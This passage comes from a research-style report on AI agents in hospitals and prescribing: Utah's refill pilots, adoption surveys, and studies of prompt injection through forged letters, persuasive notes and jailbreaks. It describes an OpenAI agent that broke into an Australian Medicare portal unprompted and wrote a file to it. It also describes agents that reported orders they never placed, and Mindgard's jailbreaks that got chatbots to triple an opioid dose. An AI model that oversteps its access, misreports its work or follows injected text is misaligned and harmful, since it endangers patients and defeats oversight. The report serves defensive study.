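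In the first phase of the refill pilots, a physician reviews each refill the AI recommends before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the AI may send the refill directly to the pharmacist. The AI may not start a drug or change a dose, and none of the pilots includes controlled substances. The programme has also excluded emergency care and unstable patients, which rules out most hospital inpatients.

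Doctronic's pilot opened to patients in January 2026. Under the original plan, as Healthesystems describes it, physicians would check refills in advance for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that reviewers would later sample about 10% of prescriptions at random. The state has since tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total, before that group can advance. The AI office must still approve the move.

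That change followed objections from doctors. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and, TechTarget reports, passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so they disagreed with the AI on about one in 15 of all requests. In the second phase, refills like these would go straight to the pharmacist.

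Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements it had reported after about three months as minor-to-moderate at worst, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. But the sample is small, and the reviewing physicians work for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review.

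The agreement rate also comes from ordinary requests, so it is a poor guide to what a hostile user could do. Outside testers found possible vulnerabilities under deliberate attack. The AI office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. That is a reasonable test of a medical service but an incomplete test of security.

Physicians were still approving every Doctronic refill when these results came out, although some press accounts described the system as renewing prescriptions autonomously. Doctronic's first 12-month term ended in October, and the AI office describes any extension as a new decision.

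Nolla's pilot began that month. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that it also has three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Nolla's AI makes a new treatment decision each time, whereas a refill repeats a doctor's earlier decision. Nolla still needs fewer patients than Doctronic to reach the stage without prior approval, probably because a wrong acne cream does less harm than a wrong heart drug.

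Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed physician's name, in every phase. Once the AI is allowed to send refills directly, the physician has approved a protocol for the system but may never have seen the patient's request. A pharmacist therefore cannot tell from the name alone how closely a doctor reviewed the request. Doctronic must label its AI-generated renewals partly for this reason, and each company must give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional.

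The refill systems are also less connected than a hospital agent. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should require Doctronic to have access to the patient's existing EHR, which the agreement had not required. An agent without that access cannot leak or alter a hospital chart. It also cannot check the patient's answers against the hospital's records, so it is more likely to miss a condition such as kidney disease if the patient forgets to mention it or hides it.

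### How many hospitals use agents

Published estimates of the share of health organisations with agents in live use range from 3% to 28%. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey for the security company Imprivata that found agents in production at 28% of health organisations and in pilots or tests at another 44%. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness* describes a survey by Microsoft and the Health Management Academy in which 3% of respondents had agents in live workflows, 43% were piloting or testing them, and a third had no plans to explore them within one to two years. *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026), an article for the consultancy BRG, cites the same 3% figure, which can easily be mistaken for BRG's own finding.

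Part of the gap is due to timing. Microsoft's survey came out around the end of 2025 and Imprivata's in the autumn of 2026, and Epic's first hospital-built agents went live in between. Microsoft also surveyed senior executives at US provider organisations, while Imprivata surveyed 250 officials in charge of security and AI strategy. An organisation that has someone in charge of AI strategy is probably further along than most.

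Survey results may depend even more on how people define an agent. When the research firm KLAS interviewed more than 3,000 people, only 17 mentioned agentic AI and only one organisation was using it, according to HIT Consultant. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) covers AI more broadly and reports that 75% of 120 health systems use at least one AI application. A respondent who counts an automatic note-taker as an agent will give a very different answer from one who counts only software that chooses its own steps.

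Both sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. Imprivata sells a product for managing the identities and access of AI agents in healthcare, so it benefits when agents are widespread and poorly controlled. Microsoft sells AI to hospitals and presents its low number as a gap that they should close. The 3% figure is too old to describe December 2026. The 28% figure is more recent, but it probably includes many tools that only read or draft, and neither survey counts agents by what they are allowed to do.

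In Imprivata's survey, 72% of respondents also said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. This is the share of leaders who know of the practice, not the share of tools that are unapproved, and it covers AI tools of any kind. It still weakens any claim about what agents in hospitals cannot do, because a list of approved products leaves out whatever staff have installed themselves.

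### Two incidents without an attacker

One such tool caused a privacy breach at a hospital in Ontario, Canada. On 23 September 2024 the transcription program Otter.ai joined an online meeting where doctors were discussing patients with liver disease. It recorded the discussion, then emailed a summary and access to the transcript to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. The transcript included the names, diagnoses and medical notes of seven patients in treatment.

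*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, traces the breach to ordinary lapses. A physician had left the hospital in June 2023, but the meeting's organiser never removed him from the invitation, which went to his personal email address against hospital policy. Fifteen months later he installed Otter.ai, which the hospital had never approved, on his own device, and the program found the meeting in his calendar. Afterwards the hospital blocked such tools on its network and asked recipients to delete the email, and 53 people confirmed they had deleted it or never received it. The hospital also asked the physician to have Otter.ai delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office told the hospital to ask Otter.ai directly, and to have meeting hosts admit participants one by one.

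Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* treats the program as the physician's AI agent, which attended a meeting in his place. On the stricter definition it is closer to a workflow, since it follows a fixed sequence of joining a meeting, transcribing it and sending the summary. Most people would also put a transcription tool at the lowest level of authority, but the harm came from the one action it could take without asking, sending an email.

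The second case involved an agent that no hospital or health agency had deployed. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Williams, 2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server, but that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

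Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact relatively minor because the data were aggregated statistics, and said that nobody had compromised the system itself. But the agent had put a file on a government server without permission. An unauthorized change like that would be far more serious in a system that holds prescriptions.

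The agent broke into the portal on 19 June without being told to and without a login from anyone in Australia. OpenAI had documented the break-in internally by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 12 weeks after the break-in, and staff did not see the email until the next day. A hospital that strictly limits its own agents would still be exposed to an agent like this one, because the weak point was a public website.

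### What each level adds to the attack surface

The table applies the three earlier questions about a hospital's attack surface to each level of authority. Each row adds to the one above it.

| Authority | Who can write to it | What it can reach | What happens when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and summarises (Epic's chart summaries) | Anyone whose text is in the chart, including staff at other hospitals and patients using the portal | Every chart it may open, and the judgement of the clinician who relies on the summary | Staff read the charts themselves, which takes longer |
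| Drafts for sign-off (Chart with Art, Heidi's agents, the first phase of Utah's refill pilots) | Also people speaking during a recorded visit and, with some products, anyone who can send an email to the clinician | Notes, messages and orders, once a clinician signs them | Clinicians write their own notes and orders, and have to find out which drafts were unfinished |
| Acts without approval of each step (the later phases of Utah's pilots) | Also patients who give it information directly, with no clinician reading it first | The pharmacy, and through it the patient, before a physician has reviewed the decision | Requests wait for a physician, who may have no spare time for them |

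## Misleading text in patient documents

Even an agent that can only read charts takes in text written by other people, some of whom work outside the hospital. The gentamicin patient described earlier has a letter in his chart from the hospital that treated him last year. If that letter is misleading, its effect on the agent depends on whether it gives an instruction or only states a false fact, and hospitals need different protection against each.

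### Instructions and false statements

In a direct injection, the person using the model types the misleading text. A patient might do this to get advice that the hospital has told its chat assistant not to give. The patient may ask the assistant anything but has no right to change the hospital's rules.

In an indirect injection, the misleading text is in a letter, web page, search result or other material that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to such an attack: a user with a legitimate task, the user's agent, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no right to direct the agent, but its text does so anyway. In the gentamicin case, the doctor asks for a draft order, the agent opens the old letter, and a passage written for software changes what the agent does next. The doctor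 has done nothing unusual and may never see the passage.

The letter could also falsely state that the man's kidneys are healthy. This gives the agent no instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in documents does not protect against it. An agent that believes the statement will do what the doctor asked, using a wrong fact. The sentence looks the same whether it is an attack or a typing error. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) makes the related point that once a system builds its prompts from stored data, ordinary tampering with the data can become an injection.

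Researchers define "prompt injection" differently. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) uses the term for any text that an attacker adds to change a system's decision, including persuasive notes that contain no instruction. Its success rates therefore include cases that a study counting only disobedience to the system's instructions would exclude.

Models are vulnerable to both kinds of text partly because hospitals want them to rely on the chart. Training gives a model general medical knowledge, but only the chart records that a particular patient had a kidney removed in 2019. Similarly, a guideline that changed last month should override what the model learned in training. A model that relies on documents in these cases will also tend to rely on a forged one, especially if it is written in the confident style of a specialist's advice.

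### How outside text enters a chart

In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify imported clinical notes and external documents as places where someone could put instructions for a model connected to an EHR. There are several kinds of these documents, with very different authors.

| Document | Who writes it | What staff lose if they discard it |
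|---|---|---|
| Referral letter | A family doctor or a clinician at another hospital | The reason for the visit, current drugs and earlier results |
| Portal message | The patient, or anyone using the patient's login | New symptoms, side effects and questions |
| Scanned page | Almost anyone, since a clerk scans what arrives by fax or on paper | Sometimes the only record of an old allergy or operation |
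| Image | Another hospital's imaging department, or a patient photographing a rash | The picture itself, and the names, dates and measurements printed on it |
| Transferred record | Many clinicians at another organisation | The patient's history before this admission |

The hospital can usually tell which organisation sent an electronic record, but a fax may show little more than a phone number. Even a reliable sender doesn't guarantee reliable text, because its records also contain letters and portal messages. Clinicians also copy passages from older notes into new ones, so a sentence from a stranger's letter can appear in a doctor's note, under that doctor's name, and the chart may not show where it came from. An agent that summarises the letter and files the summary has the same effect.

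Some text reaches the agent without entering the chart. Many medical systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a library of guidelines or research papers and adds the results to the prompt. To exploit this route, an attacker needs to get misleading text into the library.

A hospital cannot solve the problem by filtering out suspicious documents. As the table shows, staff need nearly all of this material, and much of it legitimately tells the reader what to do. A filter trained to recognise instructions aimed at software would still pass the false statement about the man's kidneys. Even against instructions, filters that screen a model's input detect only 60 to 80% of injection attempts, according to research reviewed in *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026).

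False alarms are another problem. Suppose a hospital receives 2,000 outside documents a day, and its filter wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff then have to check 20 harmless documents every day, and may go months or years without seeing a real attack. They would soon develop alert fatigue. If the agent instead ignores flagged documents, it will sometimes miss a real allergy.

### From cancer images to simulated patients

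One of the first medical experiments on prompt injection tested models that interpret cancer images. In a 2024 preprint, which *Nature Communications* published in 2025, Clusmann and colleagues reported that instructions embedded in the text or the image made the models significantly worse at detecting malignant lesions. Text inside an image can be hard to see, so a radiologist who checks the scan may not notice it. The models tested are now more than two years old, and the study matters today mainly because it showed that a filter that reads only text leaves images unprotected.

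*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025) tested models in 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient talks to the model over six turns. Each scenario had an unsafe recommendation that the model should not make. These ranged in severity from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. In the attacked dialogues, software added misleading text to the patient's third message, and the attack succeeded if the model made the unsafe recommendation in the next turn.

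The researchers ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, producing 108 dialogues with an attack and 108 controls without one. The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%), while the models made the unsafe recommendation in four of the controls. The attacks succeeded every time against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 dialogues with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused all three times to recommend thalidomide. When the simulated patient then asked whether the advice was safe, the models still gave the unsafe advice in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues.

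The abstract also gives a rate of 91.7% (33 of 36) for the most dangerous scenarios, which appears to be a mistake. The paper lists five of the 12 scenarios in that class, which should give 45 attacked dialogues. The only failed attacks it describes among them are the three thalidomide refusals, so the rate should be 42 of 45, or 93%. The figure of 33 of 36 matches the second most dangerous class.

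Lee, Jun and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three of the strongest models of October 2025, using a refined attack. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. In the fifth, Claude began to follow the misleading text but then corrected itself. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, since five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of about one half. But none of the models recommended thalidomide in any control run, so the attack clearly caused these recommendations.

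This study put the misleading text in the patient's own message, as if malicious code in the patient's browser had altered the message on its way to the model. The model therefore received the text with the user's authority. Developers train their models to follow users and to be more careful with documents, so a passage in a scanned letter should have less influence than the same passage in the user's message. The study did not test forged documents, so it could not measure this difference.

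Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, put the misleading text in the operator's standing instructions, and this changed the models' advice on drugs, tests and vaccination. Only someone who can change those instructions, such as a dishonest employee or a compromised supplier, could carry out this attack, so sending a fax would not be enough.

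### Why attack success and patient harm diverge

*MPIB*, the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), compares direct and indirect injection using 9,697 test items built from medical exam questions and research abstracts. Most of the items, 2,734 ordinary questions and 5,737 borderline ones, contain no attack and show whether a model or its defences have become too cautious. The other 1,226 are attacks, 644 direct and 582 indirect. In an indirect attack, one of the documents supplied with the question contains false or dangerous guidance.

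The researchers ran 13 openly available models, some general and some trained further on medical text. They used the tenth of the items they had held back for testing, which left 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks per model. One attack therefore changes a rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

A second model judged the harm in each answer on a scale from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical). *MPIB* defines the attack success rate as the share of attacks that led to an answer scoring 2 or more, whereas the term usually means the share of attacks that produced what the attacker wanted. The clinical harm event rate counts only answers scoring 3 or more, which could cause serious injury. The difference between the two rates is therefore the share of answers that scored exactly 2, which could mislead someone but were not seriously dangerous.

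| Model, with no added defences | Direct: score 2 or more | Direct: score 3 or more | Indirect: score 2 or more | Indirect: score 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (checked in July 2026) | not given | 62.7% | 40.6% | 0.0% |

The rates are close under direct attack but diverge under indirect attack. Lee, Jang and Choi attribute this to the content of the answers. A direct attack pushes the model towards a decision, such as a dose or advice to stay at home, and a wrong decision is usually dangerous. Under an indirect attack, the model more often repeats the document's slant or cites it as evidence without telling anyone to do something harmful. Counting every such answer as a successful attack would overstate how many patients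 are in serious danger.

However, part of the gap comes from how the benchmark was built. All the direct attacks concern emergency triage or medication, and all the indirect ones concern guidelines or general health information. A wrong answer about triage is likely to do more harm than a wrong answer about the strength of a study, whichever route the attack took. No item pairs a poisoned document with a triage or dosing question, although an agent that reads a referral letter and drafts an order would face that combination. So the low rates of serious harm from indirect injection in *MPIB* do not show that such attacks are mild, and they should not reassure a hospital whose agents help with doses.

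The exact percentages are unreliable. In one comparison, three judge models put Llama-3.1-70B's rate of serious harm under direct attack at 72%, 21% and 0%. The main judge also produced unreadable scores for about 27% of the attack results, which the researchers counted as the worst possible outcome. Leaving those out lowers Llama's rate of serious harm under direct attack from 87% to 34%. Two physicians agreed well with each other when they scored 300 answers, but their agreement doesn't show that the judge was accurate. Lee, Jang and Choi rely only on the broad pattern that indirect attacks produce a larger share of moderate failures, which held under every scoring method they tried with the main judge.

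The July check on newer models has the same weakness, so its results should be read just as loosely. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no seriously harmful answers in the 64 indirect attacks. This is an improvement over most of the 13 older models, though a true rate of up to about 5% would also fit this result. Both models also refused to answer in about 80% of those cases. Refusing is safer than repeating false guidance, but it means one bad document can keep a doctor from getting help with an ordinary question. An attacker could use such documents just to make the tool useless.

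### Notes that persuade without instructing

Sakib and colleagues tested what happens when the misleading text reads like a clinical note. They took 591 exam questions that describe a patient and ask for a decision, and added one passage to the end of each description arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. They used eight attacks from earlier research, two that gave the model an instruction and six that used persuasion. An attack succeeded if the model had answered correctly without the passage and chose the attacker's answer with it.

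A single Qwen3.8-27B model switched to the attacker's answer in 28.7% of cases and a single Llama-3.3-70B in 52.2%. Other tests used several copies of a model that play different specialists and discuss the case, because a group might outvote a misled member. With Qwen, one such system lowered the rate to 21.7% and another barely changed it. With Llama, using a group raised the rate to 60.9%.

The group fails because every member reads the same chart. A second opinion helps when the second doctor has other information or makes different mistakes, and these agents did neither. In the Llama system, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five cases without an attack and in almost two thirds with one. Having a second agent check the first therefore helps a hospital little if both read the same forged letter.

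Existing defences worked much better against instructions than against persuasion. In one of the group systems, the best available defence against each kind of attack stopped both kinds that gave instructions, but a note citing agreement among experts still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. The note contained no instructions, so a defence that looked for them could not detect it.

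When the researchers separately asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported the passage, it rejected the passage in 84 to 89% of the cases where it had been misled. So the models had enough medical knowledge to see the problem but did not use it while answering the question. Sakib and colleagues built a defence on this result.

These numbers come from exam questions, so they are more clear-cut than results from hospital work would be. Each question had a single correct answer, and every attacked case contained a false passage that directly contradicted it. In a real chart, a false statement might concern something the agent has no reason to consider, and so have no effect. It might also contradict no other entry, so checking it against the patient's findings would not help.

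False details mislead models even when nobody argues for them. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which researchers wrote fictional patient cases, each with one invented disease, symptom or test. Leading models often repeated the invented term and confidently explained it. A one-line warning in the prompt cut these errors sharply. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026), a larger study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts and found that models can pass on false medical claims that appear in realistic hospital notes. These results are at least as relevant to ordinary errors as to attacks, because a hospital's charts certainly contain wrong statements even if nobody attacks it.

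Omissions are harder to spot than false additions. Hauke and colleagues altered real discharge letters so that two older open models would omit illnesses from their summaries, and two physicians who read one model's answers flagged almost none of these cases. A fluent summary that leaves out a patient's kidney cancer looks like a summary of a patient who never had it. A clinician who signs off on the summary is unlikely to catch the omission without reading the original letter.

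### What a chatbot test says about a hospital agent

Almost all of these experiments gave a model some text and judged its answer, but an agent with access to patient records can also take actions. In the simulated record system of *PhysicianBench* (2026), agents look up blood results, notes, current drugs and past procedures, and can then create drug orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. The benchmark tests whether agents do this work well and does not include attacks, but a misled agent with the same tools could take any of these actions.

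A chatbot test is good evidence that a particular model can be manipulated by a particular kind of text. If a hospital's agent runs on the same model, the agent has the same weakness. But for a forged letter to affect a patient, it has to get into the chart, the agent has to open it, the text has to change what the model does, and the resulting action has to get past the software and the staff. The studies by Lee, Jang and Choi and by Sakib and colleagues both start with the model already reading the text, and do not cover how it got there.

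Suppose an agent opens one in five of the outside letters in a chart, a forged passage misleads the model half the time, and a clinician catches half of the resulting drafts. Then one forged letter in 20 leads to a wrong order, although a test of the model alone would show a 50% success rate. The lower rate is not reassuring if the attacker can send thousands of letters or if nobody reviews the drafts. These numbers are invented, and for most hospitals nobody has published real ones.

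An agent can be safer than a chatbot in one respect, because it can look things up. In the gentamicin example, it would find the raised creatinine in the laboratory results and might notice that this contradicts the letter. But it can also be less safe, because it reads far more text than a person would paste into a chat window and may base many later steps on a misleading passage it read early on.

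Researchers have tested attacks on tool-using agents more often outside medicine. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports attack success rates above 60% in tests where agents use several tools, and of 50 to 80% against commercial programming agents. These rates come from a mix of attacks and models, and programming agents work with code from the internet, where hostile text is easier to place than in a hospital chart. Even so, the results show that giving a model tools does not make it resistant to attack.

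*Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) gave medical agents tools for reading patient records and measured whether they opened identifying data. It ran 22,000 trials for each model, covering nine tasks, 100 patients, up to seven ways of framing the request and four levels of restriction. Some requests were framed as emergencies or as demands for the whole record. As the title suggests, an agent can open data without mentioning it in its answer, so a chatbot test that judges only the answer would miss the problem.

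### The Heidi and Doctronic disclosures

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems and sells testing tools, has reported weaknesses in two medical products already in use. In both cases, its staff typed the misleading text into their own sessions, so these were direct injections.

Mindgard got Heidi's AI scribe to stop following the standing instructions that limit it to its job. The scribe then gave diagnoses, which it is not meant to do, and dangerous information unrelated to clinical notes. Green, in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, reported for the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ that about 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff in the country's emergency departments were using the scribe. Mindgard's researcher was most concerned about doctors who trust an approved medical tool too readily and begin to ask it for diagnoses.

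Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, replied that the company had found and fixed the problem before Mindgard got in touch. He said that the exercise exposed no patient data and harmed no user, and that any general-purpose model would respond the same way to a user determined to manipulate it. Health New Zealand, the national health service, called it a minor issue confined to one test session. Green cites Australian media reports that the country's medical device regulator was reviewing the product.

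Welsh has a point about the harm, since a doctor who tricks a scribe in a private session has mostly fooled a tool that the same doctor is about to supervise. But his answer, that this is how language models behave, is also the reason to worry about Heidi's newer agents, which read email and patient charts. If typed text can make a model drop its standing instructions, a hospital should not depend on those instructions to stop the model from following text in an email. Mindgard's exercise did not test whether text in an email would have that effect.

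The other product was the public chatbot of Doctronic, the company in Utah's refill pilot. In January 2026, Mindgard got it to accept false medical guidance, after which it tripled the usual dose of an opioid painkiller and repeated false claims about vaccines. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that Mindgard wrote to the company's support team on 23 January and got an automated reply two days later that the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January that the flaws remained, and the company's system closed the request again. Mindgard says the flaws were still present when it published its report in March.

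Doctronic's founders answered that Mindgard had tested the wrong system, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026). The pilot bans dose changes and controlled substances such as opioids, and the founders say the Utah system also takes each drug from the patient's records and works from a fixed list of 190. They say other software checks doses against outside databases and sends unusual cases to a physician. By their account, the chatbot might say it would triple a dose but could not do it. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his company could neither prove nor disprove that the Utah system was different. Utah's AI office said it had known about this kind of risk before the pilot began and had designed the safeguards with it in mind.

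The founders are right to rely on limits outside the model, because a model that cannot order an opioid will not order one, whatever a user types. But the fixed list of permitted drugs does not stop someone from giving false answers to renew a listed drug that is no longer safe for them. Axios also raises the possibility that a manipulated session could distort the medical summary the model produces, which would put a physician who reads it in the same position as the doctor with the forged letter.

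In April, about a month after Mindgard's report, members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic replied that it was participating in the process as the state had designed it.

Outsiders have limited means of settling such disputes. Heidi Health (2026) promises in its vulnerability disclosure policy not to take legal action against people who report weaknesses in good faith, but it prohibits tests on live patient data or working systems without written permission. This is a sensible way to protect patients, but it means independent researchers will mostly test public versions and demonstrations. Hospitals can ask for permission or write testing into a contract, so they are better placed to find out how the version on their own wards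 behaves.

As of early December 2026, no public report documents a patient harmed by prompt injection, direct or indirect. The experiments used simulated patients, exam questions or old letters, and both companies said that no user was harmed. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that no patient has been harmed, because such harm could go unrecognized, just as the ransomware studies would miss altered records. A doctor whose patient received too much gentamicin would look for a wrong weight or a missed blood result, and would be unlikely to check whether a scanned letter contained a sentence written for the software.

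## What a misled agent can do to orders, records and privacy

A forged letter, a typing error in an old note and a model's own mistake can all lead an agent to assume that a patient's failing kidneys are healthy. The danger to the patient then depends on what the agent is permitted to do and who checks its work. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary errors, so it probably makes the checks look more reliable than they would be against an attacker, who can choose an error that the checks tend to miss.

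### Wrong orders and missing ones

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct agent runs from a simulated EHR and put one mistake into each copy. Some of the 416 faulty copies used another patient's number, ordered ten times too much or too little potassium or magnesium, or gave the right number in the wrong unit. Others used the code for a different drug or test, ignored or misreported a blood result, skipped a laboratory check that should come before the order, or reported an order the agent never placed.

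Agents also make such mistakes without being misled. Ghafouri ran two open models from 2025 through this kind of task 1,260 times, and 25% of the runs broke at least one safety rule. In *PhysicianBench*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, stronger models from the first half of 2026, had a related problem. When they failed at the ordering step, it was usually because they wrote the right action in the note but never created the order.

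Suppose the agent's note on the gentamicin patient says to repeat his creatinine the next morning, but the agent never orders the test. The laboratory has no request, so nobody takes the blood, and the next doctor reads the note and assumes a result is coming. If a misleading document has led the agent to treat the test as unnecessary, the note will not mention the test either.

Skipped steps may not show in the agent's answer. In all 38 of Ghafouri's runs with a missing laboratory check, the final answer was the same as in the correct run, and the benchmark's grading program passed every one.

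### Altered summaries and notes

An agent's summaries can also be wrong or incomplete. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians at UC San Diego Health who tried Epic's summary tool before the hospital introduced it. In 147 written comments, the physicians reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary described a patient's severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, as moderate. A doctor who trusted that summary might have delayed referring the patient for surgery.

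The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and its limit of about 8,000 tokens of input caused some of the omissions, so these counts are a poor guide to Epic's current summaries. But in *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), every model, with every data format tested, also left drugs out of medication lists more often than it invented them.

Errors can also spread from one note to the next. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) used records of 300 hospital admissions that predate AI-written notes. One model rewrote a passage in each record and added a possible diagnosis that appeared nowhere else, hedged as a doctor might. A second model summarised the whole stay. It repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when that illness often accompanies the patient's main one, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Rates for five other models ranged from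 2.5% to 31.2%. Summaries that repeated the diagnosis almost always kept it as a possibility, and standard quality scores did not detect the change.

A clinician checked 24 of the insertions and judged that only 14 were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 reached the later summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to cause unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. The sample is tiny, but it shows why a hospital would struggle to undo the effects of an attack. Correcting the original note does not correct the summaries that models and clinicians have already made from it.

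### Disclosure of patient data

A hospital can correct a wrong summary once someone notices the error, but it cannot reliably take back information that has reached a stranger. What a misled agent can disclose, and to whom, depends on which charts it can open and where it can send text. If it only answers the doctor who asked, it can at worst show that doctor a record they had no reason to see. If it also replies to patients, writes referral letters or passes text to an outside tool, the same record can reach people outside the hospital.

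A model can disclose private information even when no one is attacking it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of GPT-4 on portal messages about patients aged 12 to 17, some sent by a parent or another person acting for the patient. A reply that mentions a teenager's contraception could reveal it to that person. The model recognised 76% of the messages that came from someone else, and it disclosed confidential information unprompted in fewer than 1% of cases. Even at a rate of 0.5%, a service that drafts 10,000 such replies would produce 50 disclosures for clinicians to catch. The test used ordinary messages, so the rate under deliberate attack could be much higher.

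### What the checks on a drug order catch

The ordering software is usually the first check on an agent's draft order. The Leapfrog Group, which rates hospital safety in the United States, tests this software by having prescribers enter dangerous orders for fictitious patients into their hospital's live system and record the warnings they see. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) analysed the scores of hospitals that used one company's drug database.

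| Danger in the test order | Average share that triggered a warning, 2018 |
|---|---|
| Recorded allergy to the drug | 96.6% |
| Wrong route | 95.3% |
| Excessive single dose | 80.6% |
| Excessive daily dose | 80.4% |
| Interaction with another drug | 78.0% |
| Duplicate of a current treatment | 75.0% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 36.1% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 22.0% |
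| Any order that could kill | 81.2% |

The database caught 94% of the dangerous orders when every warning was switched on. Two of the researchers on that study work for the company that sells the database. The hospitals averaged 65.7%, because each one chooses which warnings its clinicians see. More recent scores on the Leapfrog test are around 75%, but Co and colleagues still list orders that need adjusting for poor kidney function as a weak point.

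If an agent drafted an order for ten times the right dose of gentamicin, the software would probably warn the doctor. If it didn't, the pharmacist or the pump's dose limits might still catch the error. But if the patient had poor kidney function and the agent drafted a normal dose for a man with healthy kidneys, the order would look normal at every step. The software might not compare the dose with his creatinine, the pharmacist would see the problem only by opening his blood results, and the nurse's scan would confirm that the bag matched the order.

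A false allergy entry can make the most reliable of the automatic checks harm the patient. If an agent records a gentamicin allergy that a patient does not have, the software will warn the doctor against gentamicin even when it is the right drug. The pharmacist will probably agree, and the patient may get an antibiotic that suits his infection less well, even though everyone after the agent has done their job properly. The patient could correct the entry if he is awake and someone asks him. A test that nobody orders gets even less scrutiny, since there is no order for anyone to check.

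Warnings also have to change what the doctor does, and most do not. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that clinicians dismissed 82% to 97% of dose warnings and 74% to 97% of warnings about kidney function. Many dismissals were sensible, but in one of the studies only 27% of the dismissed kidney warnings were safe to ignore. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital dismissed 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020. For a third of the dismissals, the doctor explained that they would monitor the patient.

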